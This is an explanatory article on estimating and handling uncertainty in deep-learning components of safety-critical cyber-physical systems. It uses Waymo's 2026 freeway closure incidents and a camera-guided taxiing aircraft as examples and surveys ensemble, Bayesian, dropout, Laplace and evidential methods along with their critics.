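# Uncertainty in Deep Learning Components of Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems, and the Use of Digital Twins to Handle It

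## Deep networks in safety-critical physical systems

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software monitors and controls physical processes in a feedback loop. Cars, drones, trains, lifts and power grids all contain such loops. Engineers now build deep networks into many of them, mostly to interpret camera images and other sensor data, but sometimes to predict or to steer. Such a network is called a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components make mistakes, and in a physical system a mistake can injure people, so designers need a way to judge, while the system runs, how far to rely on each output. One aid is a digital twin, a predictive model of one particular system that is updated with that system's data and used to inform decisions about it.

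A recent case shows the difficulty. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November; Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that another Waymo car tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well.

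Waymo's cars had entered closed sections of freeway before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal road safety regulator in July, lists six occasions in April when cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three followed a further software update on 6 November, which *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

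Operational uncertainty covers whatever is not known, while a system runs, about its state, its surroundings and the correctness of its models. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, lists nearly the same three items. In Waymo's case, the uncertainty was about the surroundings (whether the cones closed the car's lane) and perhaps also about the correctness of the models.

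The public record does not show how uncertain the software was. In the July filing, Waymo explained the May entries without giving figures, saying that the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software gave the closure a probability of 5%, it needs better perception. If it gave a probability of 90% and the planning software steered into the lane anyway to avoid something else, the decision rule is at fault, and better perception would change little. The software may also have computed no such probability. Under the June remedy, the cars were to slow down on detecting that they *may* be in a construction zone, but Waymo gave no threshold for "may".

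Potter notes that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, the closures can still be a serious weakness, because very few of the miles it averages over have cones across the lane. The entries also came in clusters, with five on one April day and seven on one May day. Clusters are to be expected in a fleet that runs the same software, because a scene that misleads one car will probably mislead the next.

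### The loop from sensing to acting

Khan and colleagues divide a cyber-physical system into five layers. Perception gathers data from sensors, and communication carries the data between parts of the system. Computation uses the data to estimate the system's state, such as its position and speed. Control chooses a response, and actuation carries it out through motors, brakes or control surfaces. The sensors then measure the resulting change in the physical world, and the cycle repeats.

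Their example is a quadcopter that has to hover at 10 metres. A barometer measures its height with some noise, and gusts occasionally push the quadcopter up or down. The controller compares the estimated height with the desired one and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. If the filter that smooths the readings is poor, or if the controller reacts too strongly or too slowly, the quadcopter keeps oscillating around 10 metres. This example involves no deep network. Control engineers used feedback, filtering and generous margins to deal with noise, gusts and imperfect models long before machine learning arrived.

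Learned components add a kind of error that is much harder to describe in advance. A barometer's noise has a fairly stable size, which an engineer can measure on a bench. A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be many millions. It can estimate a distance from a photograph, a task for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules by hand. But its error depends on what is in the photograph, in ways that no one can determine by inspecting the weights.

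### An aircraft on the runway centreline

For example, *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) studies an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. At each time step, the camera takes a picture, other software prepares the image, and a deep network uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The steering software computes a command from that estimate, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from a slightly different place.

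The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within 5 metres of the centreline. To measure how well the aircraft meets it, Sharifi and colleagues use a safety metric, a number that tells how far the system is from a violation:

y = |d| − 5

Here d is the actual distance from the centreline in metres, and the vertical bars mean that deviations to the left and right are treated the same. An aircraft 3.2 metres off the centreline has y = −1.8, so it is 1.8 metres within the limit. Values of zero and above count as violations.

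The d in this formula is the true distance, which Sharifi and colleagues calculate from the satellite positions of the aircraft and the centreline. The network's estimate affects the steering but is not part of the formula, so the aircraft can be in violation when the network's output is 1 metre, or safe when the output is 7 metres.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose the network outputs 3.0 metres twice, once under an even grey sky and once with a low sun shining into the lens. The steering software receives the same number both times, but the likely error may differ greatly between the two situations. Describing that difference requires a few terms from probability.

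A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that a quantity might take. Here the quantity is the true distance, given the picture. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability. The standard deviation measures the spread and is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. A quantile is the value at or below which a chosen share of the probability lies, so the true distance has a 95% chance of being at or below the 95% quantile.

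In this illustration with invented figures, the distributions for the two pictures are both normal with a mean of 3.0 metres, but the standard deviation is 0.3 metres under the grey sky and 1.5 metres in the glare.

| | Grey sky | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| 95% quantile | 3.5 m | 5.5 m |
| Chance of being more than 5 m off | below one in a billion | about 9% |

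The first of the two probabilities may be inaccurate, because real errors tend to produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The second, a one-in-eleven chance that the aircraft is outside its limit, is high enough that the aircraft should slow down, but the steering software would have no reason to slow it if it received only the output of 3.0.

The mean and standard deviation together can still mislead. If the glare has washed out all but one painted stripe, which is probably the centreline but might be another marking, the aircraft could be 1 metre off the centreline, with probability 90%, or 9 metres off, with probability 10%. The mean is 1.8 metres, although the aircraft cannot be at that distance. The standard deviation is 2.4 metres. A normal curve with these two values would have its 95% quantile at 5.7 metres, whereas the true 95% quantile is 9 metres. Safety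 usually depends on the far end of the distribution, so Sharifi and colleagues base their warnings on the tail of a predicted distribution rather than its centre.

Other parts of the system need the spread too. Khan and colleagues mention the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state that uses probability to weight each piece of information. In the simplest case, with two independent and unbiased measurements, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared standard deviation. Suppose the camera network gives 1 metre and a second sensor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, gives 3 metres. The combined estimate is 1.4 metres if the network's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and 2.6 metres if it is 2 metres. If the network outputs only "1 metre", an engineer has to fix the weight in advance, and a fixed weight will be wrong for either the grey sky or the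 glare.

The spread may come from noise that no amount of data would remove (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in what the network has learned (epistemic uncertainty). These require different remedies, but nothing described so far distinguishes between them.

### Training, operation and distribution shift

During training, engineers give the network many images for which they know the true distance, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to those distances. The engineers then test the network on images they held back from training. In operation, the weights normally stay fixed. The new images come without known distances, so the network's error goes unobserved unless another instrument reveals it.

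The error on the held-back images is a fair guide to the error in operation as long as the two sets of images are alike. This condition fails under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data met in operation and the data used for training or calibration (checking stated probabilities against observed frequencies and correcting them). Sharifi and colleagues include the angle of the sun, the cloud cover and the properties of the runway in an operating scenario, and a change in any of these can cause a shift.

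A shift can occur even when all the images are of familiar kinds. Suppose that the average error is 0.3 metres on clear images and 1.5 metres on hazy ones, and that 1% of the training and test images are hazy. The overall average error in the test is then 0.31 metres. If the aircraft moves to a coastal airfield where 60% of the images are hazy, the average error rises to about 1.0 metre, even though the network is the same and its training data included haze. Conversely, a single unusual image, such as one of a deer on the runway, can appear without any lasting change in the mixture of images.

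Shift also makes uncertainty estimates less reliable. If a network learns from clear images to output a distance and a standard deviation, the standard deviation may be as wrong in haze as the distance. The company that assembles the aircraft may have trouble noticing the problem. Sharifi and colleagues point out that system builders often buy learned components from third parties and have no access to the training data or the weights, so they cannot directly check whether current images resemble the training images.

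### Why feedback matters

Sharifi and colleagues note that the outputs of a learned component in a control loop partly determine its later inputs, since each steering command changes what the camera will see. An error therefore affects later inputs, whereas a network that sorts stored photographs can misclassify one without any effect on the next.

A simplified model of the taxiing aircraft illustrates the consequences. At every step, the steering software moves the aircraft back towards the centreline by one tenth of the estimated distance. (A real aircraft has to turn first, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the conclusion.) In the first case, the network's errors are random and independent from one step to the next, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Errors to the left and right then largely cancel over successive steps, and in the long run the aircraft's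 position varies around the centreline with a standard deviation of only 0.23 metres.

The error could instead be constant. Suppose the aircraft starts exactly on the centreline, but glare makes every estimate 2 metres too far to the right. The steering software moves the aircraft left to correct for an offset that does not exist. The aircraft is 1.3 metres left of the line after 10 steps and 1.9 metres after 30, and it settles at 2 metres. There the network's output is zero, so nothing inside the loop indicates a fault. With a constant error of 6 metres, the aircraft would cross the 5-metre limit at the eighteenth step.

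The danger of a network's errors depends on how long they persist as well as on their typical size. An error of 1 metre that changes sign from image to image may be harmless, while a smaller error that persists reduces the safety margin for as long as its cause remains. Errors caused by glare, haze or a worn marking are likely to persist, because these conditions last for many images in a row.

Feedback can also cause a distribution shift. If the training images come from well-steered runs, nearly all of them show the runway from close to the centreline. An aircraft that drifts 4 metres to one side sees the runway from an angle that is rare in those images, so the network's error may grow where the aircraft has the least room for it. A larger error can then push the aircraft further out, to views that are rarer still. Tests on stored images will not reveal this, because the images do not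 respond to the steering. Engineers have to test the system in a closed loop, either on a real runway or in a simulator. Sharifi and colleagues generated their data from simulations with the whole system in the loop.

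## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and where the distinction blurs

More or better data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. It cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, the variability that remains given the chosen inputs and model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means "head" or "tail" as whether a coin will land heads or tails. They can learn from a dictionary that *kichwa* means "head", but they cannot determine the next toss from any record of past tosses.

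Let x be the picture and y the true distance. Pictures that look alike can go with different distances, so x determines only a probability distribution over y, written p(y | x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p(y | x), which remains even for an observer who knows that distribution perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what p(y | x) is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty arises because, with limited training data, the trained network may differ from the best network of the same design. Model uncertainty arises because even that best network may differ from p(y | x), for instance if the design is too simple.

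### Splitting the variance

Nobody can observe p(y | x) directly, so engineers have to estimate the two parts. A common method uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the distance. Suppose someone picks one of the networks at random and then draws a distance from its distribution. The variance of the result follows the law of total variance:

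total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their means

Let m be the average of the networks' means. Draws from one network have an average squared difference from m equal to that network's variance plus the squared difference between its mean and m. Averaging this over the networks gives the law of total variance, in which the total is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Engineers commonly take the first term as the aleatoric part and the second as the epistemic part, because they expect separately trained networks to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data do not.

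Here is an example with five networks, each of which reports a variance of 0.16 square metres.

| | Clear runway | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the five networks | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 1.8 m | 0.4, 1.5, 2.0, 3.1, 3.0 m |
| Average of the means | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Average of the variances | 0.16 m² | 0.16 m² |
| Variance of the means | 0.036 m² | 1.004 m² |
| Total variance | 0.196 m² | 1.164 m² |
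| Total standard deviation | 0.44 m | 1.08 m |

Disagreement between the networks accounts for 18% of the total variance on the clear runway and 86% on snow. An engineer with only one of these networks would see a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in both conditions.

The figures are rough, since another five networks could easily give half or twice the variance between means. The unchanged 0.16 is also suspect, because snow probably hides some of the markings, and networks trained without snow could not learn how much spread that adds.

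Variance suits a distance but not a choice between categories, such as whether the one stripe visible in the glare is the centreline. For categories, the usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the categories. Entropy is 0 bits when one category is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction equals the average of their separate entropies plus a term called mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on which network gives it. If all five networks give the stripe a 50% chance of being the centreline, the total is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If they give 2%, 2%, 50%, 98% and 98%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but the average entropy falls to 0.31 bits and the other 0.69 bits count as epistemic. *Subjective Risk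 Decomposition* (2026) proves that the variance and entropy formulas are the same law with different measures of distance.

### When disagreement misses the missing knowledge

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data can reduce, and it is usually measured as mutual information, but the definition and the measure can contradict each other. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, which has no training data, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A prediction in the second region has one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden bit, so it is classed as epistemic. More data from the first region would not reduce this uncertainty,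 but a single observation from the second would remove it entirely.

The equivalent on the runway would be a network trained only on dry-weather pictures. A million more such pictures may not show how the markings look under snow. Even if one picture in 10,000 shows snow, a batch of 1,000 new pictures has a 90% chance of containing none. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from the kind that only different data would reduce. An engineer who responds to high epistemic uncertainty by just collecting more data could waste months on taxi tests.

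Young also shows that an ensemble's disagreement can nearly vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. In a noisy version of the same problem, the true epistemic uncertainty was constant at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The disagreement in ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats late, because all eight networks had converged on the same hedged prediction, which was the best one available from their data.

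That collapse requires a training problem with a single best solution that every network reaches. Ordinary ensembles train on one fixed dataset, which the networks can usually fit in many ways. For linear models of this type, Young proves that the variance between members depends on how widely the engineers spread the starting weights. The 1.004 on snow may therefore reflect a training setting as much as any lack of knowledge. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because, in the linear case, changing the scale of the starting weights multiplies the variance on every input by the same factor, so the ratio of 28 between snow and clear runway would not change.

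### Fog, friction and a moved centreline

In thick fog, the camera picture is compatible with a wide range of distances, and more foggy pictures would not narrow that range. If the picture is the only input, the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric. Suppose its variance is 1 square metre, and engineers add a radar that detects reflectors along the runway edge through the fog. If the average variance given both the picture and the radar reading is 0.1 square metres, the law of total variance implies that the radar accounts for the other 0.9. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when described by one feature and separate when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) describes extra measurements as a practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The radar also adds some epistemic uncertainty, because the network has to learn from new data what the readings mean.

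Uncertainty about friction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose the friction coefficient of the brakes varies across a fleet of aircraft with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a model's inputs don't identify the aircraft, it has to treat this variation as aleatoric. Data from a thousand more aircraft would give a better estimate of the spread but would not reduce it. For one aircraft, though, the coefficient is a fixed number (if we ignore wear), and the uncertainty about it is epistemic. If each braking test measures it with an error of standard deviation 0.05, nine tests reduce the uncertainty from 0.05 to about 0.016. Khan and colleagues give friction as an example of epistemic uncertainty but also list it among the physical sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Both can be right, depending on whether the model represents one machine or many. A digital twin represents one machine, so it can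 learn that machine's coefficient.

Some errors appear in neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic term. Suppose a maintenance crew has painted a temporary centreline and left the old one visible. Every runway in the training images had a single centreline, so all five networks follow the old one and estimate an offset of about 2 metres, each with a variance of 0.16 square metres. But the aircraft is 7 metres from the new line, beyond its 5-metre limit. The total variance is only about 0.2 square metres, because the networks agree.

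*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, categories and class of models are adequate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds a third term, grounding, to the usual two. Grounding measures how far the average prediction is from reality. With squared error, it is the squared difference between the predicted and true means, here 25 square metres. Calculating it requires the true distribution, so an ensemble cannot supply it. A digital twin can have a similar fault, model discrepancy, which is the error that remains even with the best parameter values.

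### The dispute over the distinction

Several recent papers conclude that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how people model the world. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that even the uncertainty of a coin toss, the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, becomes epistemic in a finer model, because anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls the boundary "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes a similar view of many, but not all, practical sources of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledged in 2019 that "reducible" becomes blurry once a learner can change its inputs.

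An experiment in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* shows that a network's size also affects its reported uncertainty. Networks learned to separate two classes whose true probabilities were known. Even with 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units (the processing units between input and output) were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. An engineer would have taken the excess for noise because more data would not have removed it, but wider networks did. In a companion experiment, a network with few training examples was over-confident, and adding data raised its uncertainty towards the correct level. So a fall in reported uncertainty does not prove that a network has improved.

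Critics also object that "epistemic uncertainty" refers to several quantities that can give opposite results. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an answer probability 1 and the other giving it probability 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum of 1 bit if measured by mutual information, which reflects disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. A learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible seems to know less, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also found incoherencies in the entropy measures.

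The most thorough critique is *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), which argues that two terms cannot cover everything researchers want to know, including the uncertainty of the current prediction, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited new data, and the noise in the data-generating process. On this account, mutual information is only an estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate. The paper proposes starting from the decision instead. An engineer first specifies how heavily to penalize different errors, which determines the measure of uncertainty. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic penalty leads to entropy. The engineer can then work out how much a given set of new data is expected to reduce that uncertainty.

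These objections are mostly right about the theory, but the distinction is still useful in practice. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves accept that it helps in choosing new data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty may not matter when a system has to decide immediately, but they point out that a system can often decline to decide, delay the decision or gather more information first.

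The aircraft on snow needs more margin in the next second because the total standard deviation is 1.08 metres, whatever the cause. Over the next few months, the engineers can address the cause. If training on pictures of snowy runways brought the five networks into agreement and left their own variances unchanged, the standard deviation would fall from 1.08 to 0.40 metres. On the clear runway, full agreement would only reduce it from 0.44 to 0.40 metres, so the engineers should accept the margin or buy a better sensor. Given the critics' work, a figure labelled "epistemic" should come with a statement of what would reduce it, whether more of the same pictures, pictures from new conditions, or a larger network.

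### Kinds and sources in cyber-physical systems

Research on cyber-physical systems often classifies uncertainty by where it arises or what it affects. Khan and colleagues sorted 186 studies, published between 2015 and 2026, into 16 kinds of uncertainty, and a study could count towards several. The most common kind, with 89 studies, is uncertainty about safety and specifications, or doubt about whether the system meets its requirements. Environmental uncertainty and model (or epistemic) uncertainty have 53 studies each, while aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the dynamics of the physical process have 48 each. Two kinds closely related to learned components are less common, with 24 studies on the quality and distribution of data and 22 on sensing and perception.

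Environmental uncertainty can overlap with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Khan and colleagues regard it as aleatoric when it reflects changeable weather or traffic, and as epistemic when designers have modelled or tested those conditions poorly. Of the 53 studies of environmental uncertainty, 18 also address aleatoric uncertainty and 12 address epistemic uncertainty.

They also grouped the sources of uncertainty, again allowing a study to count more than once.

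| Source of uncertainty | Studies |
|---|---|
| Environment and physical processes | 108 |
| Data, sensing and perception | 66 |
| Knowledge, models and decisions | 61 |
| Communication and infrastructure | 61 |
| People | 44 |
| Cyberattacks | 42 |
| Requirements, specifications and testing | 30 |
| Operating conditions and computing resources | 21 |

Although 89 studies deal with uncertainty about safety and specifications, only 30 trace uncertainty to requirements, specifications or testing. Most uncertainty about safety in this literature therefore comes from other sources, such as the weather or the sensors. Uncertainty also tends to arise late in the life cycle. Of the 185 studies that could be placed in the life cycle, 91 discuss uncertainty that arises in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both.

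The counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, which may differ from what causes accidents. Khan and colleagues searched selected venues, mostly in software engineering, and 103 of the 186 studies came from two journals. One author classified the studies by type of uncertainty, largely from abstracts, so the difference between 53 epistemic and 48 aleatoric studies means little.

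## How a deep network can estimate its own uncertainty

The taxiing aircraft's network estimates a distance. To get a standard deviation as well, engineers have to change what the network outputs, how they train it or how many times they run it. Most of these methods date from before 2021, and researchers still adapt them for robots.

### Learning the spread from past errors

The simplest change is to add a second output. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use networks that output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Training minimises

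loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true distance. A large σ² makes a large error cheaper, but the logarithm makes a needlessly large σ² expensive. Suppose that pictures taken into a low sun lead to errors with an average square of 2.25 square metres. The average loss is then 11.3 if the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, 0.9 if it outputs 1.5 metres, and 1.7 if it outputs 5 metres. The minimum is at 1.5 metres, the square root of 2.25. The network thus learns the typical size of its errors on pictures of that kind, although nobody ever labelled a picture with its uncertainty.

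This method adds almost no computation at run time. It captures aleatoric uncertainty and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. It does not reliably flag unfamiliar pictures, because σ² was fitted only to the training pictures.

Engineers who distrust the normal curve can train the network to output quantiles instead. This method, quantile regression, uses the pinball loss. For an output q that should be the quantile at level τ, the loss is

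- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 times the gap between the true distance y and q when y is above q, and 0.05 times the gap when y is below. Raising q by a centimetre therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 centimetres when y is above q and increases it by 0.05 centimetres when y is below. These changes cancel out on average when y is above q in 5% of cases, which makes q the 95% quantile.

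The pinball loss does not require the distribution to have a particular shape. In the example of the single stripe in the glare, where the aircraft could be either 1 or 9 metres off the centreline, a normal curve put the 95% quantile at 5.7 metres. The correct value is 9 metres, where the average pinball loss is 0.36, compared with 0.53 at 5.7 metres.

Each quantile needs its own output, and a network can output a 90% quantile that is higher than its 95% quantile unless the design rules this out. Estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data, because only about ten pictures in 10,000 have a true value above the 99.9% quantile. Like a learned variance, quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty and are of little use on unfamiliar pictures. Conformal prediction can correct their average coverage, under conditions that a later section explains.

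### Averaging over possible networks

Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and these settings can give different distances for a new picture. A Bayesian neural network treats the weights θ as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The engineers choose a prior distribution p(θ), and Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior distribution given the training data D:

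p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The prediction is an average over all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. The variance between their mean predictions is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations of these normal distributions to maximise

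E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term measures how well networks drawn from q fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. At run time, software draws perhaps 20 sets of weights from q and runs the network with each. The spread of the outputs is often too narrow, because separate normal distributions cannot represent weights that have to change together, or several distant settings that all fit well.

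Sampling from the posterior itself is more accurate but slower. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that reconstructs the strain at 168 points on a carbon-fibre specimen from 12 strain gauges. The network is intended for digital twins of structures such as aircraft wings. They chose Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, over variational inference because accuracy mattered more to them than computing time. After discarding 100 steps, they collected 1,000 sets of weights. The network has only about 22,000 weights, so the example doesn't show that the method would suit a large network that processes camera images.

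The reconstruction was good, with an R² above 0.9, but the size of the epistemic uncertainty depends partly on settings that Cho and colleagues chose by hand. Before sampling, they divided the learned noise standard deviations by 20 to balance them against the prior. In a linear model with plenty of data, that step alone would make the epistemic standard deviation 20 times smaller. Their test data came from the same eight types of specimen as the training data, so they did not check how the uncertainty changes for an unfamiliar crack.

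Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to set up. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each picture through the network many times, and use the variance of the outputs as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani introduced the method in 2016 as an approximation to variational inference. It needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, note that the repeated runs often take too much computation to be worthwhile.

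It also has a weakness in principle. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers may set the dropout rate without using it. Suppose the last layer adds 100 contributions of 3 centimetres each to get 3.0 metres. If each contribution drops out with probability 10%, and the software scales up the rest to preserve the average, the output has a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. At 50%, with the same weights, it is 0.30 metres. Training on a million pictures instead of a thousand would change these figures only by changing the weights.

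The Laplace approximation starts from a network that the engineers have already trained. Near the final weights, the training loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. The method treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on those weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the bowl's curvature matrix H. In a steep bowl, even a small change to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the weights are well determined. The epistemic variance of an output is approximately

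gᵀ H⁻¹ g

where g lists how fast the output changes with each weight. With one weight and a curvature of 400, the weight has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05. If the output for some picture changes by 2 metres per unit of weight, its epistemic standard deviation is 0.1 metres. For a picture where it changes by 30 metres per unit, the figure is 1.5 metres.

For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so engineers often apply the method to the last layer only. This assumes that the earlier layers have kept the relevant information. If they turn a snowy picture into the same internal numbers as a clear one, both pictures get the same uncertainty. Even with all the layers included, the method describes only the neighbourhood of one solution.

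### Deep ensembles, and why their members can agree and be wrong

A deep ensemble covers several solutions by training several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five, trained on the same data but each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, which the ensemble combines using the law of total variance. The method assumes that the networks disagree wherever the data don't determine the answer. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, though all five can run in parallel.

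"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" also reports experiments that trained each network on a random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples on average, and resampling made the results worse in these experiments. The networks in a typical deep ensemble are therefore all trained on the same examples.

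Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain in their position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same pictures reflects the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. It doesn't show how the answer would have changed if the engineers had collected different pictures, and it cannot show an error that all the members share.

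The error of network i in an ensemble can be written as b + rᵢ, where b is common to all the networks and rᵢ varies between them. The variance between the networks depends only on the rᵢ, because b shifts every output by the same amount. If the satellite antenna that supplied the training distances was mounted half a metre to the left of where the engineers believed, all five networks learn the same half-metre error. If the rᵢ are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.54 metres for a single network and 0.51 metres for the average of five. Averaging more networks would not bring it below 0.50 metres. Held-out pictures would not reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same error.

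Correct labels do not prevent shared errors either. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with a rapidly oscillating, nearly noise-free curve on the left and a smooth but noisy curve on the right. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, kept all the networks from following the oscillations. Their epistemic uncertainty on the left should have been high, but it stayed low because they had all missed the curve in the same way. Their aleatoric uncertainty was too high because the variance output included the systematic error as if it were noise, so an engineer who trusted these estimates would have bought a better sensor instead of changing the network.

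Engineers can make shared errors less likely by using networks with different designs or training them on pictures from different sources. They need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a surveyed position on the runway, to detect a shared error.

### Evidential regression and its critics

Five networks may not fit on an aircraft's computer. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed to get both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a probability distribution over the unknown mean and variance of y. From these they calculate

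- the prediction: γ
- the aleatoric variance: β / (α − 1)
- the epistemic variance: β / (ν(α − 1))

ν can be interpreted as the number of "virtual observations" that support the predicted mean. If α = 3, β = 0.32 and ν = 16, the aleatoric variance is 0.16 square metres and the epistemic variance is 0.01.

The training loss has two parts. The first measures how well the resulting distribution of y (a Student t-distribution, similar to a normal distribution but with heavier tails) fits the true distances. The second is a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which lowers the evidence wherever the prediction is wrong. Engineers choose the constant λ. Setting it to zero makes the network over-confident, and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty.

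On nine small benchmark datasets, the method took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for dropout or an ensemble, each with five parallel runs. Its average scores for the quality of the predicted distribution were the best or close to the best on each dataset. These results helped make the method popular but do not show whether the epistemic variance is correct.

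Meinert and colleagues showed that the data do not determine it. The fit depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so very different outputs can fit equally well. Here are two settings, both with α = 3:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| ν | 16 | 0.16 |
| β | 0.32 | 0.047 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.16 m² | 0.02 m² |
| Epistemic variance | 0.01 m² | 0.15 m² |
| Total variance | 0.17 m² | 0.17 m² |

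Both settings give exactly the same distribution for y, so they fit any data equally well. Only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the smaller ν wherever the prediction has any error.

The method seemed to work because its supposed epistemic uncertainty mostly reflected how slowly the network had learned each region. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. The penalty reduced ν fastest where the errors were large early in training. The supposed epistemic uncertainty did rise outside the range of the data, but the estimated aleatoric standard deviation was 0.7 or less instead of 3. In a second experiment, on estimating depth from photographs, longer training also made a plain network that output a mean and a variance better at separating familiar indoor scenes from unfamiliar driving scenes.

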